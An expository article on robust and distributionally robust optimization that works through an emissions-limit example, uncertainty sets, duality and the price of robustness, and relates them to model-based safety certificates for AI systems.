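# Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization as a Safeguard for Plans at the Edge of a Safety Constraint

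## Why optimal plans press against their constraints

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems with uncertain data. People use it to find decisions that stay within their limits for every value the data might take in a stated range. In distributionally robust optimization, a closely related method, the unknown is a probability distribution, and the decision must remain acceptable under every distribution in a set. Both methods developed in operations research and engineering, on problems such as ordering stock and designing bridge trusses and antennas. They are also relevant to a newer question in AI safety, which is how far to trust a mathematical proof of safety that relies on an imperfect model of the world.

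An ordinary optimization problem starts with a decision, a list of numbers $x$ that someone is free to choose. An objective $f(x)$ measures how good the decision is, and constraints of the form $g_i(x) \le b_i$ rule some decisions out. The decisions that satisfy all the constraints make up the feasible set, and solving the problem means finding the one with the largest $f(x)$. (Many textbooks minimize $-f(x)$ instead, which is equivalent.) If the objective and the constraint functions $g_i$ are weighted sums of the decision variables, the problem is a linear program, and its data are the weights and the limits $b_i$.

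In practice most of those data are estimates, but planners usually treat them as exact. The problem solved this way is the nominal problem, and its solution is the nominal solution. A constraint is active if the solution meets it with equality. A constraint's margin is the distance, in its own units, between its nominal value at the chosen decision and its limit, so an active constraint has a margin of zero.

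Nominal solutions tend to have active constraints. Suppose a decision $x$ lies strictly inside the feasible set, so that every constraint has some margin, and the objective rises in some direction $d$. A small enough step along $d$ uses only part of the margin, so it leads to a better feasible decision, and $x$ is not optimal. The same argument applies at every interior point where the objective can still rise, so the optimum lies where the constraints block further improvement, unless the objective peaks inside the feasible set, as with an oven that bakes best at 220 degrees and can reach 250. A linear objective that depends on the decision has the same slope everywhere and therefore no peak, so the solution of a linear program with such an objective always lies on the boundary.

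A small example makes this concrete. A factory runs two processes with outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each process emits 2 units of a pollutant per unit of output, the regulator allows 100 units of emissions, and the owner wants as much output as possible:

$$\max\; x_1 + x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x_1 + 2x_2 \le 100, \quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

Any split that totals 50 is optimal, and it emits exactly 100, which leaves no margin. If the true emission rate is 1% higher than the estimate, 2.02 instead of 2, the factory emits 101 and breaks the limit. With an output of 45 units, it would emit 90.9 and stay within the limit despite the error.

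If the error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the optimal plan breaks the limit half the time. Better measurement makes these violations smaller but not less frequent.

Errors can also change which plan looks best. Suppose both true rates are 2, but a faulty instrument gives 1.98 for the first process. The nominal solution now puts all production there, about 50.5 units, and the factory emits 101. If the instrument had given 2.02 instead, the nominal solution would have used only the second process, and the error would have done no harm. The nominal solution therefore favors processes whose emission rates are underestimated.

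### How bad the violations get in practice

*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examines what happens in less tidy problems, using 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of mostly real-world problems used to benchmark solvers. According to *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), the study treated coefficients as exact if they appeared in an equality constraint or were simple fractions with a denominator of at most 100, and treated the rest as uncertain. This favors the nominal solutions, since almost any error in an equality constraint's coefficients would cause a violation.

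They then solved each problem with CPLEX, a commercial solver, and perturbed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, this made the nominal solution violate some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) add in *Robust Optimization* that the violation exceeded 100% in 6 of those 13 problems and reached 210,000% in the worst, PILOT4.

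Constraint 372 of PILOT4 shows where such numbers come from. It requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.387, and at the nominal solution the sum equals 23.387 to machine precision. The sum is a small difference between two large quantities. One variable, with a coefficient of exactly 1, contributes about +104,958, and the other terms together contribute about −104,935. Those other terms have coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819, which look like measurements of some technological process and are unlikely to be right beyond three or four digits. If the measured coefficients are all off by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum drops by 104.9, about 450% of the required minimum, from +23 to about −82.

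(The 2002 survey attaches the 450% to errors of 0.01%. This looks like a slip: the listed coefficients allow only about 45% at that level, and the 2009 book has 0.1%.)

Random errors typically cause smaller violations than the worst case, which requires every error to point the wrong way at once, but the violations can still be large. In *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization*, Nemirovski (2012) considers independent random errors of up to 0.1% in the same constraint. In 1,000 draws, the nominal solution violated the constraint half the time, as expected for an active constraint, and by more than 150% of the right-hand side in 18% of the draws.

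In 77 of the study's 90 problems, the random errors produced no violation above 50%. An active constraint makes a violation likely, but a large violation usually also requires big terms that nearly cancel. Because violations are measured as a percentage of the right-hand side, they also look larger when the right-hand side is small. The study shows that the size of the data errors alone is not enough to predict the size of the violation, and that a tiny error can ruin the plan in some ordinary industrial problems.

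This can happen even when the data are correct. Nemirovski points out that a plan often can't be carried out exactly as computed, and that carrying out $(1+\xi)x_j$ instead of $x_j$ has the same effect on a linear constraint as an error of the same proportion in the coefficient of $x_j$. His example is an antenna with ten concentric elements, each given a weight so that the combined radiation pattern comes close to a target that varies between 0 and 1. With the optimal weights, the pattern is never more than 0.059 from the target. With random errors of up to 0.01% in the weights, the largest deviation averages 5.7, and the share of energy going in the intended direction drops from 85% to about 16%. The mechanism is the same as in PILOT4. Errors this small can do so much damage only if the terms in the sum run to tens of thousands and cancel almost completely.

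Repairing the plan when the error comes to light is sometimes possible, but it can be costly too. MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, a chapter in the documentation of a commercial solver, describes a toy production problem in which slight data errors make the optimal plan infeasible. Adjusting the plan to the actual values lowers the expected profit from the nominal solution's 8,820 to 7,843, a loss of 11%. Repair also requires that someone notice the error in time and that the harm be reversible, and planners cannot count on this when the constraint is there for safety.

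### Certificates that rest on a model

The same weakness matters for a proposal in AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and the safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, for instance with a proof that anyone can check or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

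The emissions problem is a simple example with all of these parts. Its world model is the emission rate of 2 per unit of output, its specification is the limit of 100, and its verifier is a line of arithmetic. The plan to produce 50 units passes, and the proof is correct, but it only shows that the plan is legal if the model is right. If the true rate is 2.02, the plan emits 101 and is illegal.

A plan certified against a model, optimized or not, is safe only as far as the model is right. Optimization adds to the risk because a pass-or-fail test treats emissions of exactly 100 the same as emissions of 60. Someone who picked a plan for unrelated reasons might land at 60 and stay safe even if the model is poor. An optimizer searches all the passing plans for the one with the best objective value, and in doing so uses up whatever slack the certificate leaves. The stronger the search, the less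 likely a plan is to be safe by luck.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. Their definition allows a set of world models, or a distribution over them, in place of a single one. It also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively. They leave open how large the over-approximation should be and whether any plan worth carrying out would still meet the specification under it. Robust optimization is a body of mathematics about these two questions, developed mostly on problems much smaller and better understood than the world an advanced AI system would act in.

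### Two responses and where they came from

Engineers have long used a cruder remedy, which is to add a safety margin. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that designers of railroad bridges usually make the bars thicker than the calculation requires, by perhaps 30 to 50%, to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. This works well where experience has shown how much margin is enough, but a margin chosen without that experience can be far too small. For example, raising the right-hand side of constraint 372 by 50% would add about 12 units of margin, against a possible shortfall of 105.

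Stochastic programming, a more mathematical remedy, gives the uncertain data a probability distribution and requires the constraints to hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. But somebody has to know the distribution, and Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that one even exists for a problem like PILOT4, which has a single true but unknown set of coefficients. They argue that one can reasonably claim only that the true values lie in certain intervals around the nominal ones.

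Robust optimization starts from that claim. It replaces the nominal data with an uncertainty set, the set of parameter values or outcomes against which the decision must hold, and assigns them no probabilities. Distributionally robust optimization uses probabilities but does not assume they are known, so the decision must hold against a set of probability distributions, called an ambiguity set.

Both go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who between 1939 and 1950 developed the rule of ranking decisions by their worst possible outcome. Herbert Scarf applied the idea to distributions in 1958, in a study of the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) recounts that Scarf assumed the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. He found the distribution with that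 mean and variance that maximizes the seller's costs, then chose the order quantity that minimizes this maximum. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the field to this study, and the term "distributional robustness" to Huber's 1981 work on statistics with outliers.

The version with sets of parameters had a slower start. Soyster published it for linear programs in 1973, and by Nemirovski's account the field ignored it for over two decades. Interest revived in the late 1990s. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, credit the revival to the work of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski and of El Ghaoui and his co-authors, together with faster computers and new algorithms for convex problems. A constraint that must hold for every point in a continuous set amounts to infinitely many constraints, so the method had little practical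 use until people could solve such problems at scale. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) gave the general formulation for convex problems, which considers only decisions that satisfy the constraints for all data in the uncertainty set and chooses the one whose worst objective value over that set is best.

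## The robust counterpart and the smaller feasible set it leaves

The robust counterpart of a problem has the same objective and stricter constraints. Suppose constraint $i$ is $g_i(x,u) \le b_i$, where $u$ stands for the uncertain data, and let $\mathcal U$ be the uncertainty set. The robust counterpart is then

$$\max_x\; f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x,u) \le b_i \;\text{ for all } u \in \mathcal U \text{ and every } i.$$

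The planner can put an uncertain objective in the same form by maximizing a new variable $t$ subject to the constraint $t \le f(x,u)$ for all $u$ in $\mathcal U$. The plan then achieves at least $t$ for any data in the set.

Each value of $u$ has its own feasible set, and the tightened feasible set is the intersection of them all. Adding members to $\mathcal U$ can therefore remove decisions but never add any, and if the nominal data belong to $\mathcal U$, the tightened set lies inside the nominal one. If the constraints are linear in $x$, each $u$ gives a convex polyhedron, so the intersection is convex whatever the shape of $\mathcal U$. Bertsimas and colleagues note that a robust problem is for the most part tractable when its tightened feasible set is convex and membership in that set can be tested efficiently.

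*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists the assumptions behind the basic method. The planner fixes all decisions before learning the data, tolerates no violation for data inside the uncertainty set $\mathcal U$, and is responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data lie inside it. The robust counterpart therefore does not ensure that the constraint holds for data outside $\mathcal U$, although it may.

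In the emissions problem, suppose that each process's rate may lie anywhere in $2 \pm 0.2$. The single constraint $2x_1 + 2x_2 \le 100$ becomes $1.9x_1 + 2.13x_2 \le 100$, $2.2x_1 + 2.2x_2 \le 100$, and so on, with one constraint for every pair of rates in a square. There are infinitely many such pairs, and a solver needs a finite list. But a given plan satisfies all of these constraints if it satisfies the one that is hardest for that plan, so they are equivalent to

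$$\max_{a \in \mathcal U}\; a^\top x \le b.$$

The robust constraint is a single constraint that contains an optimization problem, and the worst case in the uncertainty set may change with $x$. The method is practical when a formula or a short list of ordinary constraints can replace the inner maximum.

### Protection terms for a box, an ellipsoid and a budget

Write each coefficient as $a_j = \bar a_j + \hat a_j \zeta_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the nominal value, $\hat a_j$ is the stated uncertainty, and $\zeta_j$ is the error as a fraction of $\hat a_j$. If $\mathcal Z$ is the set of errors to guard against, the robust constraint is

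$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \beta(x) \le b, \qquad \beta(x) = \max_{\zeta \in \mathcal Z} \sum_j \hat a_j x_j \zeta_j.$$

The protection term $\beta(x)$ is the part of the limit that the plan must leave unused under the nominal data. Its form depends on the shape of $\mathcal Z$.

A box allows every error to take any value between −1 and 1, independently of the others. The worst case sets each $\zeta_j$ to 1 or −1, whichever has the same sign as $x_j$, so

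$$\beta_{\text{box}}(x) = \sum_j \hat a_j |x_j|.$$

This is Soyster's model from 1973. To keep the problem linear, the planner replaces $|x_j|$ with a new variable $y_j$ and adds the constraints $-y_j \le x_j \le y_j$.

An ellipsoid limits the combined size of the errors, $\sqrt{\sum_j \zeta_j^2} \le \Omega$, so they can't all be at their worst together unless $\Omega$ is large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum $\sum_j (\hat a_j x_j)\zeta_j$ is at most the length of the vector $(\hat a_j x_j)$ times the length of $\zeta$. The two are equal when the vectors point the same way, so

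$$\beta_{\text{ell}}(x) = \Omega \sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2 x_j^2}.$$

The result is a second-order cone constraint, which is no longer linear but is handled well by standard solvers. If the errors are independent and $\hat a_j$ is the standard deviation of coefficient $j$, the square root in the formula is the standard deviation of the whole left-hand side. MOSEK compares the constraint to an engineer's rule that a random quantity never exceeds its mean plus three standard deviations, with $\Omega$ in place of the three.

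A budget set, which Bertsimas and Sim proposed in 2004, allows at most $\Gamma$ coefficients to deviate, each by up to its full $\hat a_j$. If $\Gamma$ is a whole number, the worst case picks the $\Gamma$ coefficients that can do the most damage:

$$\beta_{\Gamma}(x) = \text{the sum of the } \Gamma \text{ largest values of } \hat a_j |x_j|.$$

Setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives the nominal problem, and setting $\Gamma$ to the number of uncertain coefficients gives the problem with box uncertainty. Both $\Gamma$ and $\Omega$ control how much protection the plan has, and under some assumptions about the errors they also determine a bound on the probability of a violation.

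### How duality turns the budget set into a linear program

The formula for $\beta_\Gamma$ is easy to evaluate for a known plan, but a solver needs constraints written in terms of the unknown plan. Writing one linear constraint for each choice of $\Gamma$ coefficients would work in principle, but with 30 uncertain coefficients and $\Gamma = 10$, this would require about 30 million constraints.

Linear-programming duality avoids the list. For a fixed plan, let $w_j = \hat a_j |x_j|$ be the damage that coefficient $j$ can do, and let $s_j$ be the fraction of that damage it actually does. The protection term is the optimal value of

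$$\max_s\; \sum_j w_j s_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j \le \Gamma, \quad 0 \le s_j \le 1.$$

Fractional values of $s_j$ do not raise the maximum, because the best choice is still to set $s_j = 1$ for the $\Gamma$ largest $w_j$. Now take any nonnegative numbers $z$ and $p_j$ with $z + p_j \ge w_j$ for every $j$. For every permitted $s$,

$$\sum_j w_j s_j \;\le\; \sum_j (z + p_j)\, s_j \;\le\; \Gamma z + \sum_j p_j.$$

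The first step uses $w_j \le z + p_j$, and the second uses the limits on $s$. Every such choice of $z$ and $p$ therefore gives an upper bound on the damage. The lowest of these bounds is exact. To reach it, let $z$ be the $\Gamma$-th largest $w_j$ and $p_j$ the amount by which $w_j$ exceeds $z$, or zero if it does not. The right-hand side then equals the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $w_j$.

A plan is therefore safe against the whole budget set exactly when some $z \ge 0$ and $p_j \ge 0$ satisfy

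$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Gamma z + \sum_j p_j \le b, \qquad z + p_j \ge \hat a_j |x_j| \;\text{ for every } j.$$

The solver chooses $x$, $z$ and $p$ together. Any bound within the limit is enough, even if a lower one exists. Replacing $|x_j|$ as before makes the problem linear. For 30 uncertain coefficients, the reformulation adds 31 variables and 30 constraints, plus those needed for the absolute values.

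Delage (2024), in *Quantitative Risk Management Using Robust Optimization*, calls the extra variables a certificate. Anyone with the plan and the values of $z$ and $p$ can confirm with a few sums that the constraint holds for every member of the set, without searching the set. If no such values exist, the plan is not robust.

The same steps work for any bounded set with flat sides. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the robust counterpart of a linear program is also a linear program if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, and a second-order cone program if the set is an intersection of ellipsoids that has a nonempty interior. In both cases, the counterpart's size grows only polynomially with the size of the set's description. Problems that are not linear programs often have no such tractable counterpart. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust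 optimization* (2026) notes that in most cases the inner maximization has no explicit solution, and that some robust counterparts of convex problems are computationally intractable.

### The emissions problem with three uncertainty sets

For the factory, $\hat a_1 = \hat a_2 = 0.2$. The box is a square of possible rates around (2, 2). An ellipsoid with $\Omega = 1$ is the circle that just fits inside this square, and it leaves out the corner where both rates are 2.2. The budget set with $\Gamma = 1$ allows only one rate to be off at a time, so it is a cross inside the circle. Filling in the cross to make a diamond doesn't change the worst case, since a linear function reaches its maximum over the diamond at one of the tips.

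With the box, the constraint is $2.2(x_1 + x_2) \le 100$, so total output is at most 45.5 and any split is optimal. With the ellipsoid it is

$$2(x_1 + x_2) + 0.2\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} \le 100.$$

For a given total, the square root is smallest when the two outputs are equal. If both equal $q$, then $4.283q = 100$, and each process produces 23.35 units. Under the budget uncertainty set, the protection term is 0.2 times the larger output. This is also smallest when the outputs are equal, so $4.2q = 100$ and each process produces 23.81 units. The certificate for this plan, $z = 4.76$ with both $p_j$ equal to zero, shows that neither process can add more than 4.76 to the nominal emissions of 95.24.

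| Uncertainty set | Total output | Nominal emissions | Margin | Emissions if both rates are 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal problem) | 50.0 | 100.0 | 0 | 110.0 |
| Budget, $\Gamma = 1$ | 47.6 | 95.2 | 4.8 | 104.8 |
| Ellipsoid, $\Omega = 1$ | 46.7 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 102.7 |
| Box | 45.5 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 100.0 |

The even split works like a diversified portfolio. If the factory put everything into one process, the ellipsoid and the budget set would allow no more output than the box, because a single rate can reach 2.2 in all three sets. The extra one or two units come entirely from spreading production and assuming that both rates won't be far too high together. That assumption is reasonable if the errors have separate causes. If the same badly calibrated instrument measured both rates, they would be wrong together, and the plans in the second and third rows would break the limit.

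### Where the robust optimum lies

All three robust plans leave a margin on the nominal data, but they are not in the interior of the set that the optimizer searched. The argument about nominal solutions applies to the tightened feasible set as well, so the optimum normally lies on its boundary, where

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j^* + \beta(x^*) = b.$$

The plan $x^*$ has a margin of $\beta(x^*)$ against the nominal data and no margin against the worst case in the uncertainty set. The exceptions are the same as before, mainly objectives that peak inside the feasible set.

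An error just outside the uncertainty set can therefore break the constraint. The box plan emits exactly 100 if both rates are 2.2, and 100.45 if both are 2.21. More generally, if the errors are a fraction $\delta$ larger than the worst member of the set, in the same direction, the plan exceeds the limit by $\delta\,\beta(x^*)$. At rates of 2.21, the errors are 5% larger than the box allows, so the excess is 5% of 9.09, or 0.45.

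A plan stays within the limit for all rates that satisfy $a^\top x^* \le 100$, and these always extend well beyond the set, so not every error outside the set does harm. With output of 45.5 split evenly, the factory stays within the limit as long as the two rates average at most 2.2, as rates of 2.4 and 2.0 do. If all the output comes from the first process, the same rates lead to emissions of 109, which is over the limit. Under the box counterpart, these two plans are equally good because their worst cases inside the box are equal. Gorissen and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of the method, which Iancu and Trichakis discovered. Focusing on the worst case can leave a plan needlessly poor in other cases. The proposed remedy is to optimize a second time for some other scenario while keeping the worst-case value fixed.

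In practice, a robust plan can tolerate errors much larger than those it was built for. Ben-Tal and colleagues designed an antenna with 40 rings, whose combined signal had to stay between 0.9 and 1 over a range of directions. They built one robust design with a box uncertainty set and another with an ellipsoidal set, both for errors of up to 0.1% in the ring weights, then tested them with random errors of up to 2%. In 100 draws, the box design never violated the requirement and the ellipsoidal design missed it by at most 0.009, whereas the nominal design missed it by as much as 23,756. Random errors seldom all push in the most harmful direction, so the test does not rule out a worse result from errors that do.

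### A margin that depends on the decision

A fixed safety margin of 9.1 would replace the emissions limit of 100 with 90.9, and the factory would produce 45.5 units, as with the box. The two methods agree here only because both processes have the same stated uncertainty. Unlike a fixed margin, $\beta(x)$ grows with the scale of the plan and with the uncertainty of the coefficients the plan relies on, so the optimizer can reduce it by changing the plan.

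The box protection term often has an advantage over a fixed margin because it favors plans with smaller uncertain terms. It grows with the size of every uncertain term, even when the terms nearly cancel on the nominal data, as the huge terms do in constraint 372 of PILOT4.

In MOSEK's drug-production example, the optimizer changes a plan in this way. A company can extract an active ingredient from either of two raw materials. At the nominal contents, a gram of the ingredient costs \$10,000 from the first material and \$9,995 from the second, so the nominal solution uses only the second. But the stated uncertainty in the content is 0.5% for the first material and 2% for the second. At the low ends of these ranges, a gram costs about \$10,050 from the first and \$10,199 from the second, so the robust solution uses only the first.

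Delage gives a larger example with 150 stocks, in which stocks with higher expected returns also have wider ranges of possible returns. The first stock has an expected return of 15% and the narrowest range, from 12.7% to 17.4%. The last has an expected return of 20% and a range from −9% to 49%. Without protection, the optimizer puts all the money into the last stock. With full protection, it puts everything into the first. With a budget of four deviations, its portfolio has an expected return of 18.6%.

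All of this assumes the stated uncertainties are right. Suppose both emission rates can really be anywhere in $2 \pm 0.2$, but someone has recorded the first as $2 \pm 0.05$, perhaps after a few measurements on a calm day. With the box, the constraint becomes $2.05x_1 + 2.2x_2 \le 100$, and the best plan puts all production into the first process. The ellipsoid and the budget set still spread production, but very unevenly.

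| Uncertainty set | Share of output in process 1 | Total output | Margin | Emissions if rate 1 is 2.2 and rate 2 is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, $\Gamma = 1$ | 80% | 49.0 | 2.0 | 105.9 |
| Ellipsoid, $\Omega = 1$ | 94% | 48.8 | 2.4 | 106.8 |
| Box | 100% | 48.8 | 2.4 | 107.3 |

With correctly stated uncertainties, none of the robust plans would emit more than 100 at these rates. The mistake shrinks the margin and also shifts production toward the process whose margin is too small. With the ellipsoid and equal nominal rates, each process's output is inversely proportional to the square of its stated uncertainty, so understating one uncertainty by a factor of four changes an even split to 16 to 1. The planned output is also higher, at about 49 units instead of 45.5 to 47.6, so comparing the plans by output gives no reason to suspect the mistake.

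The same problem occurs in the nominal case, where the optimizer favors processes whose emission rates are underestimated. When the decision variables can't be negative, the box counterpart is the nominal problem with every rate replaced by the upper end of its range, so it favors processes whose upper ends are underestimated. This is an improvement, since the upper end includes some allowance for error, but it doesn't remove the bias. The optimizer treats an uncertainty that is small because many careful measurements support it the same as one that is small because it was barely investigated. An effect missing from the model adds nothing to the protection term.

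A fixed margin does not have this weakness. Holding back 9.1 units keeps the factory legal for all rates in the true range, even if the recorded information about the first process is wrong, but whoever sets the margin has to know that 9.1 units is enough.

### Separate worst cases and uncertain equalities

Robust optimization protects each constraint against its own worst case. It is often described as planning for the worst-case scenario, which is misleading when there are several constraints, because their worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose the regulator replaces the joint limit of 100 with a limit of 50 for each process, and the planner keeps the budget set with $\Gamma = 1$, so that at most one of the two rates is wrong. Each constraint still has to hold when its own rate is 2.2, so each process can produce at most 22.7 units, and the total is 45.5, the same as with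 the box. Under the joint limit, the same budget set allowed 47.6.

The constraints can be treated one at a time without approximation, because a plan fixed in advance satisfies all of them for all data exactly when it satisfies each one for all data. Each constraint therefore depends only on the range of its own data, which is the projection of the uncertainty set onto that data. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) concludes that a planner may replace the joint set with the product of its projections without changing the robust counterpart. Ruling out combinations of errors across constraints does not enlarge the feasible set unless it also narrows the range of the data within some constraint.

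A planner who could wait for the data could do better. In a toy problem from Gorissen and colleagues, the planner maximizes $y_1 + y_2$ subject to $a_1y_1 \le 1$ and $a_2y_2 \le 1$, and knows only that $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \le 1$. A plan fixed in advance must allow for $a_1 = 1$ in the first constraint and $a_2 = 1$ in the second, so it can achieve at most 2. A planner who learned $a$ first would get at least $2\sqrt 2 \approx 2.83$, because the two coefficients can't both be 1.

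Because each constraint must hold for its own worst case, two ways of writing the same nominal problem can also have different robust counterparts. Gorissen and colleagues take the constraint $|x_1 - \zeta| + |x_2 - \zeta| \le 2$ for all $\zeta$ between −1 and 1. Every pair $(\theta, -\theta)$ with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 satisfies it. Such a constraint is commonly made linear by introducing a new variable for each absolute value. If these variables have to be fixed before $\zeta$ is known, each must be large enough for its own worst $\zeta$, and the only remaining solution is $(0, 0)$. They advise against splitting the uncertainty in one constraint over several.

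The effect is most severe for equality constraints. Textbooks often turn an inequality into an equality by adding a slack variable $s \ge 0$ for the unused part of the limit. For the factory this gives

$$a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + s = 100.$$

Nothing changes in the nominal problem. In the robust counterpart, however, a single fixed value of $s$ must satisfy the equation for every pair of rates, which is possible only if the rates have no effect. The only robust plan is $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ with $s = 100$, so the factory shuts down only because the constraint is written as an equality. An uncertain equality leaves no room for a safety margin, since a deviation in either direction violates it.

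Some equalities can be replaced by inequalities. In a transportation problem, for example, "deliver exactly the demand" can become "deliver at least the demand", because shipping more would only add cost. Other equalities describe a consequence of the decision, such as the inventory left at the end of a month, which nobody has to choose in advance. The planner can use the equation to eliminate that variable, or let its value depend on the data. Which variable the planner eliminates can matter. In the equation $\zeta_1x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 1$, solving for $x_2$ avoids the division by the uncertain $\zeta_1$ that solving for $x_1$ requires. That division would make the remaining constraints nonlinear in the uncertainty and much harder to handle.

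## The price of robustness

The price of robustness is the loss in objective value between the nominal solution and the robust one. With the box, the factory's output falls by 4.5 units, from 50 to 45.5. The term comes from a 2004 paper by Bertsimas and Sim, *The Price of Robustness*, which examines how much of this loss a planner can avoid by accepting a small chance of violating the constraint.

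The price of robustness depends on how much margin the uncertainty set requires and how much each unit of margin lowers the optimal value. The second quantity is the constraint's shadow price, the rate at which the optimal value rises when the planner raises the constraint's limit. In the emissions problem, one more unit of permitted emissions allows half a unit more output, so the shadow price is 0.5. The factory's three robust plans have margins of 4.8, 6.6 and 9.1, and each reduces output by half its margin.

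In most problems the relation is only an inequality. Let $v(b)$ be the nominal problem's optimal value when the limit is $b$, and let $\lambda$ be the shadow price. A robust plan $x^*$ with margin $\beta(x^*)$ also satisfies the nominal constraint with the lower limit $b - \beta(x^*)$, so its objective value is at most $v(b - \beta(x^*))$. In a convex problem, each further unit taken off the limit costs at least as much as the one before. Therefore

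$$\text{price} \;\ge\; v(b) - v\big(b - \beta(x^*)\big) \;\ge\; \lambda\,\beta(x^*).$$

With several uncertain constraints, the products of shadow price and margin add up.

### Small uncertainty sets with small and large prices

A tiny uncertainty set should cost almost nothing, and usually it does. Werner (2005), in *Costs and benefits of robust optimization*, proves this for convex problems under two conditions. Some decision must satisfy the nominal constraints strictly, with margin to spare (a Slater point), and the objective and constraint functions must not change faster than some fixed rate $L$ as the decision or the data change. If $\delta$ is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest distance between two of its members, then

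$$\text{price} \;\le\; 2\mu L\,\delta + o(\delta).$$

Here Werner has merged all the constraints into one, $\mu$ is the largest shadow price of that constraint, and $o(\delta)$ is a remainder that shrinks faster than $\delta$. For small sets, halving the diameter roughly halves the bound.

Werner also gives a version of the bound without the remainder. If a known decision leaves a margin of $m$ on the nominal data, a bound of the same form holds for every uncertainty set with a diameter of at most $m/2L$. The shadow price in this bound comes from a problem with the constraint tightened by $m/2$, so a planner can find an upper bound on the price of robustness by solving two ordinary problems.

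Without a Slater point, even a tiny amount of uncertainty can make the price of robustness jump. In one of Werner's examples, rewritten here as a maximization, the planner maximizes $x + y$ with both variables between $-s$ and $s$, subject to $ux \ge 0$ and $uy \le 0$. The nominal value of $u$ is zero, so every decision satisfies both constraints with equality, and the best value is $2s$. If $u$ can instead lie anywhere between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the first constraint must hold for both positive and negative $u$, which forces $x = 0$, and the second likewise forces $y = 0$. The best value falls to zero, so the price is $2s$ for any positive $\delta$, however small. In another example, no plan is feasible for any positive $\delta$.

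An equality constraint has no Slater point either, which is why the factory shut down and lost all 50 units when the emissions limit was written as an equality.

The price can also shrink more slowly than the uncertainty set. If the data enter a problem through $\sqrt u$ near $u = 0$, where the square root is infinitely steep, the price can be proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. Better measurement that reduces the uncertainty by a factor of 100 then reduces the price by only a factor of 10, rather than by the factor of 100 expected under linear scaling.

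### How much protection independent errors need

Full protection against a box is wasteful if the errors are independent, because many of them will then cancel. Bertsimas and Sim worked out how large the budget $\Gamma$ must be to make a violation unlikely. They assume that each error $\zeta_j$ lies between −1 and 1, has a distribution symmetric around zero, and is independent of the others. The distributions can otherwise be anything. If $n$ coefficients are uncertain, a plan that is safe against the budget set then satisfies

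$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\Gamma^2}{2n}\right).$$

The proof is short when $\Gamma$ is a whole number. Let $w_j = \hat a_j|x_j|$ again be the damage coefficient $j$ can do, let $S$ contain the $\Gamma$ coefficients with the largest $w_j$, and let $r$ be the smallest $w_j$ in $S$. (If $r$ is zero, the plan already has full protection.) Because the errors are symmetric, the signs of the $x_j$ don't matter. The plan has set aside a margin of $\sum_{j\in S} w_j$, so a violation requires

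$$\sum_{j \notin S} w_j\zeta_j \;>\; \sum_{j \in S} w_j(1-\zeta_j) \;\ge\; r\sum_{j \in S}(1-\zeta_j).$$

Dividing by $r$ and rearranging gives $\sum_j \gamma_j\zeta_j > \Gamma$, where $\gamma_j$ is 1 inside $S$ and $w_j/r \le 1$ outside it. A violation therefore requires a weighted sum of independent errors, with no weight above 1, to exceed $\Gamma$. For any $\theta > 0$, Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of this sum gives

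$$\Pr\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\zeta_j > \Gamma\Big) \;\le\; e^{-\theta\Gamma}\prod_j \mathbb E\big[e^{\theta\gamma_j\zeta_j}\big] \;\le\; e^{-\theta\Gamma + n\theta^2/2},$$

since each expectation is at most $e^{\theta^2/2}$. Setting $\theta = \Gamma/n$ gives the bound.

Their tighter bound replaces the exponential with coin tosses. When $n + \Gamma$ is an even number, it equals the probability of at least $(n+\Gamma)/2$ heads in $n$ fair tosses:

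$$\Pr(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k \,\ge\, (n+\Gamma)/2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

The bound falls in a straight line between these values of $\Gamma$. A fractional budget such as 33.9 allows 33 coefficients to deviate fully and one more by 90% of its range. The table gives the budget needed to keep the probability of violating one constraint at or below 1%.

| Uncertain coefficients | $\Gamma$ from the exponential bound | $\Gamma$ from the tighter bound | Tighter $\Gamma$ as a share of full protection |
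|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 27 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 48% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105.0 | 5% |

The required budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of coefficients. If the worst errors in all the coefficients affect the constraint equally, a constraint with 200 coefficients needs a sixth of the margin that the box requires. With five coefficients, it needs the full box margin, because all five errors can be at their worst with probability 1/32, which is above 1%.

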